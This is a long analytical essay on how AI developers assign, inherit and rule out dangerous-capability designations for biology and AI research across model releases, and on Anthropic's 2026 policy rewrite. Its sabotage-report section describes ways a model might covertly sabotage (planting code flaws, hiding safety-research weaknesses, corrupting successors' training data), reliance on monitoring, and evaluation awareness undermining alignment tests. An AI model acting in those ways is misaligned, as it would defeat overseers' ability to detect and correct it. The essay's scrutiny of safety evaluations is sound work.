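A developer may also fail to keep a promised filter switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use disabled the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the traffic from the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Because the filters were off, even a correct designation for the models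 would have made no difference to these conversations.

### From "cannot rule out" to "treating it as"

The wording changed along with the policy. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had described the evidence, saying it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections it used for Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

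The newer phrase describes what Anthropic did, and it would be true whether the chance that the model is dangerous were 2% or 98%. A reader who sees only that phrase learns which safeguards the model has, but not how dangerous Anthropic thinks it is.

Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026, falls between the two. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but that Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, "which we have conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 didn't exist when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, as the new policy took effect a week later. Anthropic had placed Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 by comparing it with Opus 4.6. In the Sonnet 5 card, it used that choice of safeguards as a precedent for judging capability.

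The evidence for Sonnet 5 was nevertheless fairly strong. It exceeded the 80% mark on one long virology task and scored 79% on the other. On the virology questions with images, it scored 45%, about twice the expert average. It was weaker at evading DNA-order screening, producing workable designs that evaded at least one screening method for 5 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic's threshold for even low concern was all 10.

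Anthropic had reason to give the lower scores little weight, because Sonnet 5 skipped small steps that the graders rewarded and limits on an outside database had interfered with a few subtasks. Anthropic concluded that the results showed strong CB-1 capabilities and justified the protections. I think a careful reader would agree, since two of the three tests strongly support that conclusion.

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic gave only the upper of its two 2025 thresholds for the long virology tasks and called scores above it "notable". Without the lower threshold, a score of 30% would no longer have had any stated consequence, so the test could support a designation but not justify lifting one.

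Anthropic also described Sonnet 5's abilities more firmly in its online summary than in the system card. The system card called the results "consistent with" significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and repeated that it was hard to be confident. In the summary, Anthropic wrote, "We think it is capable of significantly helping" such people, which is close to a finding that the model has reached the threshold. The underlying tests were the same, so the summary seems to leave out the doubt, and someone who read only the summary would get the wrong idea of what Anthropic had established.

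Anthropic expressed the doubt again when it described Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. In nearly the same terms as in the Sonnet 5 card, it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passes the threshold, but that each new model is broadly more capable than models it has conservatively treated as passing. It described Claude Opus 5.5 as "broadly as capable" as those earlier models. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reduced the conclusion to a clause about treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

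Reviewers have followed this shift in attention. MCNAIR noted that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, and that its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace or speed up experts. That is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but it means the evidence about the lower threshold gets older with each release.

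### What Sonnet 5.5 inherited and what it did not

Anthropic still makes some decisions model by model, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On three automated tests related to CB-1, Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 and at least as high as Sonnet 5. These results support the designation, since it is sound to extend a designation from one model to another that is at least as capable.

But Anthropic had two sets of biological safeguards by then. The broader set, used for Opus 5.5, also restricted legitimate research that someone could misuse. Anthropic used the narrower set from Opus 5 for Sonnet 5.5, even though Sonnet 5.5 nearly matched Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's overall capability index (167.93 against 169.12). Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 on novel weapons and similar to or below Opus 5, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research.

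The basic CB-1 designation carried over with little argument, but Anthropic used new evidence to decide how broad the filters should be. This seems reasonable because most users never notice a narrow weapons filter, while a broad biology filter gets in the way of scientists, so it's worth some testing to avoid applying it unnecessarily.

### Safeguards that already cover the product

A developer that has built a filter for one model can add it to the next at lower cost. In the earlier calculation, safeguards cost 10 and were worthwhile above a probability of 1.25%. If reusing the filter reduces the cost to 4, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Testers who start with a probability of 30% and use the same weak test would then need ten failures in a row, instead of eight, to justify leaving the safeguards off.

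This makes inheritance more likely even if nobody compares the models or makes a promise. The filter still has drawbacks, because it has to run on every conversation and will turn away some legitimate users of each new model. Inheritance is not automatic, since Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 without the ASL-3 standard when it already had ASL-3 classifiers running on other models.

Anthropic reasoned that its earlier arguments about how monitoring and security limited Opus 4.6's opportunities for sabotage also applied to Sonnet 4.6, because both models had the same monitoring and security. This reasoning holds as long as Sonnet 4.6 is no better than Opus 4.6 at getting around them.

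### OpenAI and Google after the first designations

In August 2025, a few weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It again said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

By February 2026, OpenAI had dropped the disclaimer from its short statement of the biology designation. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High in biology, like other recent models, with the safeguards it used across the GPT-5 family. The same card includes a full disclaimer for the new cybersecurity designation. OpenAI thus explained the uncertainty when it first made each designation, and later referred to the biology designation as an established fact about its models.

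OpenAI chose to carry the High designation forward from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5. Its framework didn't require this, because the company had not determined that GPT-5 had reached High. The choice was easy to defend, since it would have been odd to release a generally stronger model without the protection given to ChatGPT agent.

Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for biological and other weapons, but in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it concluded that the newer model had not reached that level. It found that the model's information was accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly increase what attackers with low to medium resources could do.

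Under Google's framework, designations don't pass automatically to newer models. A new assessment decides the matter, and an earlier alert doesn't shift the burden of proof. A later "not reached" is also consistent with the weaknesses that experts had found in Deep Think's answers. But Google had considered its evidence on Deep Think inconclusive, so a later "not reached" is persuasive only if it rests on better evidence, not just on similar weaknesses in another model.

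### A rule, a habit or a rebuttable presumption

| Model | Date | Ground given | Fresh evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Same precaution as Opus 4 | Voluntary automated tests |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High "similarly to ChatGPT agent"; no definitive evidence | Biology tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Outscored Opus 4.1 on many tests; could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks | Automated tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 |
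| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Ruled out the need for ASL-3 | Automated rule-out tests |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Critical level not reached | New assessment |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in biology, like other recent models | Biology tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | At or below Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 | Automated tests |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | More capable than models treated as CB-1 | Three automated CB-1 tests |
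| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | As capable as models treated as CB-1 | Expert red-teaming, aimed at CB-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Three automated CB-1 tests |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Four automated CB-1 tests |

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies contain no rule that a model inherits the designation of the one before it. Under such a rule, Haiku 4.5 would have needed an exemption, and Anthropic would not have had to justify Sonnet 4.5's designation by its scores.

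Anthropic's approach is best described as a "rebuttable presumption" that a new model needs the safeguards. The 2025 policy required the company to make the case that a model didn't need them, and Haiku 4.5 shows that automated tests alone could be enough. Since then Anthropic hasn't reported a successful attempt, and by Sonnet 5 it had stopped stating a score on the virology tasks that would count in the model's favour, so it seems to be starting to apply the presumption out of habit.

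It isn't quite clear from the record whether the designation has become a habit, because the later models were poor candidates for clearance. Haiku 5.5 is the most natural test because it was small and well behind the frontier, but it did about as well as Sonnet 5, and such scores would not have ruled out ASL-3 under the May 2025 cutoffs. Sonnet 4.6 is a closer call because its weapons-related scores were lower, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have considered whether it could be released without the designation. A new model that scored like Haiku 4.5 would provide clearer evidence. If Anthropic gave that model CB-1 safeguards without trying to rule out the threshold, "habit" would be the better word.

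OpenAI's repeated biology designations are closer to a habit than a requirement, since its framework does not require the company to show that each new model doesn't warrant the designation. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro afresh instead of carrying over the earlier finding.

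## When the next threshold can no longer be excluded

By late 2025 Anthropic routinely released its large models under ASL-3, so the only capability decision that could still affect a release was whether a model had reached the next level. The same burden of proof applied to the thresholds at that level, AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic determined that neither model crossed either threshold, but warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

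Failing to exclude CBRN-4 could have had much more serious consequences than failing to exclude AI R&D-4. Both models already had the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 required, so Anthropic only had to write the case about misaligned goals, which would take some staff time. CBRN-4 required ASL-4 safeguards, which were still undefined in May 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic called its work on the underlying threats preliminary. Anthropic could therefore have been left with a model it was not allowed to release if it had failed to exclude CBRN-4.

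### The AI research tests run out

Anthropic's automated rule-out tests for AI R&D-4 are short research and engineering jobs. By November 2025 the scores were no longer low.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Speeding up a kernel (best run) | 100× | 252× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental setup |
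| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests) | 90% | 69% | 66% |
| Hard software problems (an easier checkpoint) | 22.5 of 45 | 21 | 21.2 |

Anthropic said that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had both "roughly reached" the cutoffs it had set for straightforwardly ruling out the next threshold. It added that Opus 4.5 had barely reached them. By Opus 4.6, it considered the tests saturated and planned to stop using most of them.

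The kernel result is the hardest to reconcile with a rule-out. In this test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that does heavy computation. Anthropic estimates that a 200× speedup represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300× speedup about forty. With the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), the best run of Opus 4.6 reached 190×, just below the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, the model reached 427×, above the forty-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, were limiting some of the model's performance.

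The evidence required to rule out a threshold must cover what other people could elicit from a model. If a new scaffold can double the score on one task, a better scaffold might raise scores on others, though probably not all by as much. A program can time a kernel after every attempt, which suits a scaffold that keeps the model trying, but most of a researcher's work gives no such instant feedback.

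Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own tests and to analyse the results. The company considered the risk of using the model this way small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. But an error introduced this way could affect many tests at once, and more testing on the same infrastructure would not reveal it.

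### What sixteen employees were asked

With the benchmarks exhausted, Anthropic relied on staff impressions to rule out AI R&D-4. For Opus 4.5, 18 technical employees, mostly recruited from the 30 staff who used the company's coding tool most, each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and if their median estimate of their productivity gain was below 3×. None thought it could, and the median estimate was 2×.

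For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, deliberately including some who were not heavy users. The question was harder this time: whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of better scaffolding and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic did not set a cutoff in advance, as it had before. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

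Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's capabilities on reflection. The headline result became 0 of 16.

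METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the most detailed outside examination of the survey. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the way the headline implied. The accurate result was fifteen people below 50% and one who had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

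A bigger problem is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen employees had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would still have been 0 of 16. The survey can't distinguish a 30% chance from a 1% chance, and the case for a precaution depends on that difference.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers pointed towards danger. If each of the eleven reassuring answers had an independent 10% chance of resting on a misreading that made the model look weaker, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. METR had no reason to think that the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, and it considered the follow-up a minor flaw, along with the small sample and the wording. The survey's title included the safety level in question,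 and its key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic could have cleared the model without the follow-up under the standard it used for Opus 4.5, because five of sixteen is less than half and the median productivity gain was again a doubling. But meeting that standard is weak evidence about what the model can do. Critics of the Opus 4.5 card had already pointed out that if even a quarter of a company's researchers thought a model could replace a junior colleague, that would be substantial evidence that it could.

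The survey still has some value. A model that could do entry-level research across the company should get many positive answers, as Anthropic said it would expect, and this one got few even at first. Consistent with this, staff reported that the model missed the wider effects of its changes, struggled to revise a plan when new information came in, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic's records of internal use also contained many tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that a new researcher would have found easy. This evidence makes it believable that the model was below AI R&D-4, but it doesn't show how far below, and Anthropic itself wrote that "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

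### The biology trial and its changing mark

For CBRN-4, Anthropic relied most on an uplift trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results that would each be an important signal of rising capability: an uplift above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group using the model.

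People using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's average, and made 5.8 critical failures. The control group must therefore have averaged about 0.339. The uplift would have reached 2× if that average had been 0.334, but no trial of this kind can measure a difference of half a percentage point.

Opus 4.5 came much closer to this mark than Claude Opus 4 had come to the limit in its CBRN-3 trial. Yet Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.5, although it had counted Opus 4's near miss against that model and declined to rule out CBRN-3. Anthropic considered the CBRN-4 marks highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and good written protocols may not translate into laboratory success.

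Opus 4.6 helped slightly less than its predecessor. Its users scored 0.52 on average and made 6.6 critical failures, against 0.61 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. These figures are from the February card and differ a little from the November ones. The Opus 4.6 groups had three days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four, which makes the results hard to compare and may explain some of the apparent decline.

Anthropic had meanwhile lowered the cutoff for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. Fewer failures mean a more capable model, so the change allowed models to improve considerably more before crossing the cutoff. It didn't affect the outcome for Opus 4.6, which was above both cutoffs. Anthropic said the new figure better represents the obstacles people face when physically carrying out a complex protocol.

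As a rough calculation, suppose a protocol has 18 points where it can fail critically, each independent of the others. About one protocol in 180 would have no failures at the old mark, an average of 4.5, compared with about one in seven at the new mark of 1.8. The old mark was very cautious if the danger lies in flawless protocols. But a rule-out test is useful because it gives a warning while the model is still well short of the threshold, and the new mark leaves much less room for that.

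The other biology evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out marks on all six computational biology tasks, where Opus 4.5 had passed three. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, it scored 60%, compared with 52% for Opus 4.5 and 14% for biology PhDs on part of the set. In a second uplift trial, twenty molecular biologists designed novel biological workflows, and those using the model scored about twice as high as the control group. But the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, and the criterion set in advance required at least some participants to succeed fully. More than a dozen red-teamers found the model good at summarising literature and generating ideas quickly, but overconfident and poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

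Anthropic concluded from this that Opus 4.6 did not cross CBRN-4, but conceded that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. It attributed part of its doubt to a limited understanding of who the attackers would be, which capabilities they would need, and how those capabilities would translate into harm. Some of that information is restricted. This admission is serious under the 2025 policy because a compelling threat model was one of the four parts of the required showing. Read literally, the policy means that a showing with a gap in its threat model fails regardless of the trial results.

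| Model and threshold | How Anthropic described the evidence | Determination | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, CBRN-3 | Unable to rule out | Treated as crossed | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Opus 4.5, AI R&D-4 | Rule-out marks roughly reached | Not crossed | A promise of sabotage reports for later models |
| Opus 4.6, AI R&D-4 | Clean rule-out difficult, margin unclear | Not crossed | A sabotage report |
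| Opus 4.5 and 4.6, CBRN-4 | Rule-out less clear than it would like | Not crossed | More work on threat models, tests and safeguards |

### A safety case without a designation

Anthropic made the disputed AI R&D-4 determination matter less by committing, in the Opus 4.5 card, to write a sabotage risk report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It would then comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It is far easier to judge whether a new model is better than Opus 4.5 than whether it could do a researcher's whole job.

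In 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4 to prepare for requirements its policy might later impose. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. For Opus 4.5, instead of writing a full report, Anthropic relied on a preliminary alignment audit and on its belief that it could make at least as strong a case as it had for Opus 4. The audit found less misaligned behaviour than in other recent models.

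The first report under the new promise was Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model might, for example, hide weaknesses in safety research, plant flaws in code, or corrupt the training data of its successors. The argument has several steps:

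- Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use, and Opus 4.6 resembles them.
- Tests, interpretability work and monitoring found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of this kind.
- It has limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace or to carry out complex long-term plans, so monitoring and security should catch ambitious sabotage.

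Anthropic thought it had a weaker case against misalignment that appears only in particular situations, and it relied more on monitoring there. It put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

This mostly satisfies the rule in substance for AI R&D-4. Within days of release, Opus 4.6 had both the security and the written case that the rule requires, so a formal designation would have added little protection. The report also took little enough work that even a small chance that the model had crossed the threshold justified writing it.

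The report only partly substitutes for a designation, though. Anthropic published it on 10 February, after the model was already on sale, whereas a designation would have required the case before release. A designation would also have triggered a follow-up assessment to exclude the next level, AI R&D-5, for which Anthropic had only preliminary measurements. Finally, the report covers only harm that the model itself initiates. AI R&D-4 was also meant to give warning of AI progress accelerating beyond what safety work can keep up with, and a model that initiates no harm could still contribute to that.

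Anthropic wrote the report "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities", but two of its steps still depend on such assessments. One requires that Opus 4.6 cannot hide its goals, and the other that it cannot execute long, complex plans. The second is close to the long-horizon competence that the employee survey was meant to assess. If a better scaffold revealed more of that competence, both the rule-out and the sabotage case would become weaker.

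METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which METR thought might have weakened the alignment results. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident without the preceding weeks of public use, which had passed with no major incident.

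Anthropic had no comparable middle course for CBRN-4. A document could not substitute for ASL-4 safeguards, which were much more demanding, so the decision depended entirely on whether Anthropic determined that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic made that determination with an acknowledged gap in its threat model.

### Agreement with the conclusion, not with the case

The critics mostly thought that Anthropic had reached the right answer. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it found the published evidence "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original risk report. METR based its agreement on its own testing and on the absence, after months of public use, of any credible report that the model had automated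 a dangerous field of research.

This is good evidence about Opus 4.6 but a poor defence of the decision to release it, because much of it came from the release and wasn't available when Anthropic made the decision. If the model had been more capable than Anthropic believed, people would have been exposed to its risks in the months after launch.

METR also questioned the step from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk". AI systems might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any model meeting the definition of AI R&D-4. On whether ruling out full automation was enough, METR recorded its own view as uncertain. (Anthropic could block publication of the review under the terms of the pilot arrangement, but it asked for no redactions.)

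Other critics had said much the same about Opus 4.5. They thought the model was very likely below the thresholds, but they based this on its apparent continuity with earlier models and on outside measurements of how long a task it could complete, not on the system card. One suggestion was that Anthropic should build research tasks lasting a week or two, lower the share of employees needed to raise an alarm, and let outsiders review the biology evidence. Another was that it could admit that good capability testing had become too hard and that it was making a best guess, which offered little assurance.

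The Opus 4.6 card drew sharper criticism, although release under ASL-3 was again accepted as correct. On this view, the process was breaking down because Anthropic turned to softer evidence each time a model passed the tests meant to exclude a threshold, and it had not stated how many worried employees would have forced a different result. A company following such a process could be right about this model yet have no reliable way to notice a mistake about the next one.

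Some critics also argued that Anthropic had to rule out AI R&D-4, not just find it unlikely. Under the policy, Anthropic only had to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. But "unlikely" can hardly have meant any probability below 50%, and the survey's main question could show only that the probability was below 50%.

Anthropic replies across the two cards that the critics expect too much from short tests. AI R&D-4 describes a person's whole job, including weeks of self-directed work and collaboration, and a model may pass every well-defined exercise without being able to do that job. Building a representative set of longer tasks might take more resources and reveal less than watching the model at work inside the company. Expert judgment already decides much of the biology assessment, so Anthropic saw relying on it for AI research as an extension of existing practice. Anthropic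 acknowledged that this rule-out was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected, with high probability, that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

These are fair reasons to stop relying on the old tests, but they don't explain why an uncertain result should be recorded as "not crossed". Under the 2025 policy, an inconclusive assessment counted against the model. Anthropic compared its caution over Opus 4.6 with its treatment of Opus 4 at CBRN-3, when it had said openly that it could not exclude the threshold. Saying the same about AI R&D-4 would have required little beyond the report it was already writing.

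### How OpenAI excludes the Critical level

OpenAI's framework makes the upper threshold easier to exclude on paper. A system card can classify a model as High, which implies that it is below Critical, without the affirmative case that Anthropic's policy required.

The tests that support a High designation provide little evidence about Critical. A model that passes all three cyber tests used for GPT-5.3-Codex might be slightly or far above their level. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same limitation, and that benchmark tests known flaws, while Critical concerns unknown ones.

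A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways, so OpenAI has to exclude both. A model's failure to break into a hardened browser is mainly evidence that it can't exploit unknown flaws. The model might still combine ordinary weaknesses, stolen passwords and deception into a new kind of attack, which could also qualify as Critical.

OpenAI has one advantage in cybersecurity, because testers can safely give a model the real task. If a well-equipped model makes many attempts on hardened software and finds nothing, that is far better evidence than a survey or a written protocol. In biology, excluding Critical raises the same problems as excluding CBRN-4.

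When OpenAI could not exclude Critical cyber capability for Astra in August 2026, it applied extra controls during development and accepted the delay. This resembles Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 at CBRN-3 more than its treatment of Opus 4.6 at either higher threshold. OpenAI could apply controls to an unreleased model while it kept testing, whereas Anthropic made its CBRN-4 determinations for models it was about to sell.

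## What Anthropic's 2026 policy put in the rule's place

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version, 3.0, no longer requires the company to act as though a model has crossed a threshold whenever the company fails to show otherwise. Anthropic must still say whether it believes a model has crossed each threshold, but an uncertain answer has no fixed consequence. Instead, the company must publish an overall argument about how much risk its models pose and why their benefits justify that risk.

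### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced the change, it wrote that its thresholds had worked as internal requirements but had failed to persuade others to act. The thresholds had made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which led staff to build the ASL-3 classifiers. Anthropic had also hoped to show its evidence to governments and rival developers when a model reached a threshold, and to urge them to act too. That required clear evidence, but Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

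Biology was Anthropic's example of a "zone of ambiguity". Claude models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished.

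Slow trials are better at confirming danger than at ruling it out. If a trial shows that an old model gives substantial help, newer and more capable models presumably give at least as much. But the newer models might give a lot of help even if the trial shows that the old one gives little.

The 2025 rule worked well under ambiguity as long as only Anthropic had to act on it. In the earlier example, passing one easy test raised the probability of danger to about 17%, far above the 1.25% at which safeguards became worthwhile. A company can act on a 17% probability by itself, but a government is much less likely to impose expensive rules on a whole industry just because one developer can't rule out danger. Anthropic called this "a weak external case".

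Anthropic also worried about what its old policy would require next. It had left most of the safeguards above ASL-3 undefined, and it now doubted that one company could put them in place alone. It cited a report on the security of model weights in which RAND, a research organisation, describes its SL5 standard, meant to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

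On a less flattering reading of the timing, Anthropic dropped the rule shortly before it was likely to block a release. Anthropic had just described its exclusion of CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6 as less clear than it would like, and failing to exclude that threshold would have required safeguards that it hadn't defined. It came close to saying this itself when it said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

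### From a failed showing to a risk report

| | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must argue | The model is sufficiently far below the threshold | How high the remaining risk is, and why the benefits justify it |
| What follows if the evidence is inconclusive | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed | Nothing fixed |
| When it must make the argument | Before releasing a notably more capable model | Every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
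| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks |
| When outside review is mandatory | Never as a veto; experts comment | When a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold, or when the Trust asks for it (since April) |

Each risk report covers all of Anthropic's public models together, and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if withdrawing the model would change little because of rivals' models.

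A risk report improves on the old procedure in one respect, because it has to address how well the safeguards work as well as what the models can do. It can also reflect the difference between a 30% and a 90% chance that a model is dangerous, whereas a fixed safeguard level is the same in both cases.

The new procedure is weaker when the evidence is poor. Under the 2026 policy, careless testing may only lead Anthropic to express less confidence in its conclusion, whereas under the 2025 rule it should have led to stronger safeguards, because Anthropic could not have shown that the model didn't need them. In its next system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told readers to expect less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", which it said belonged to a policy built around yes-or-no thresholds.

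Anthropic also replaced its CBRN thresholds with CB-1 and CB-2, which leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

### The dropped commitment and Anthropic's reply

At the start of its 2025 policy, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on what other developers did. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

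The two lists nearly match for known weapons (CB-1), because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, but they differ greatly for novel weapons (CB-2). For these, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's SL4, one step below SL5.

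The company argues in its defence that the danger comes from all developers together. If Anthropic paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

This argument depends on how much Anthropic's research and example reduce the expected loss from rivals' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model carries an expected loss of 100 and Anthropic's carries 10. If Anthropic withdraws, the total falls from 110 to 100. Staying is better only if it reduces the rival's loss by more than 10%. A 20% reduction would bring the total to 90, but a 5% reduction would bring it only to 105. Nobody has measured the real reduction, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is large.

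The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz, who thought in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had given up nearly every commitment that could affect a release. In his view, the fixed safety levels had constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a commitment. A duty to make a "strong argument" does neither, because "they decide what is a good argument". He called the absence of a gate before deployment the most important omission. This is slightly overstated, since the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't specify any finding that would require the officer to refuse.

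Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair point about the old policy's wording, but it doesn't help people who relied on the commitment, because a promise that a company can revise is still useful if the company has to revise it in public before breaking it.

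GovAI took a middle position. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice, and thought the new reports would make the company more transparent. It also worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Anthropic retained two conditional promises. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match their protections or delay. Mowshowitz pointed out that neither promise covers a close competitor with weaker safeguards, which he considered the most likely case.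 Anthropic's collective-action argument is about that same case, so the company probably left it out on purpose. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "significant help"

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy, in April 2026. Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model from the public because of its hacking ability, but still had to address the CB-2 threshold. At the time, a model met that threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

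Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet it. More than a dozen specialists had tried to develop attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours each to write a plan with the model's help, and graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

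Anthropic's thresholds for these tests worked differently from its earlier ones. It would have treated the ratings as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 capability only if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given the model a 4. This resembles a rule-in threshold, which a model can fall well short of and still be dangerous, so missing it is weaker evidence of safety than failing an easy test would be.

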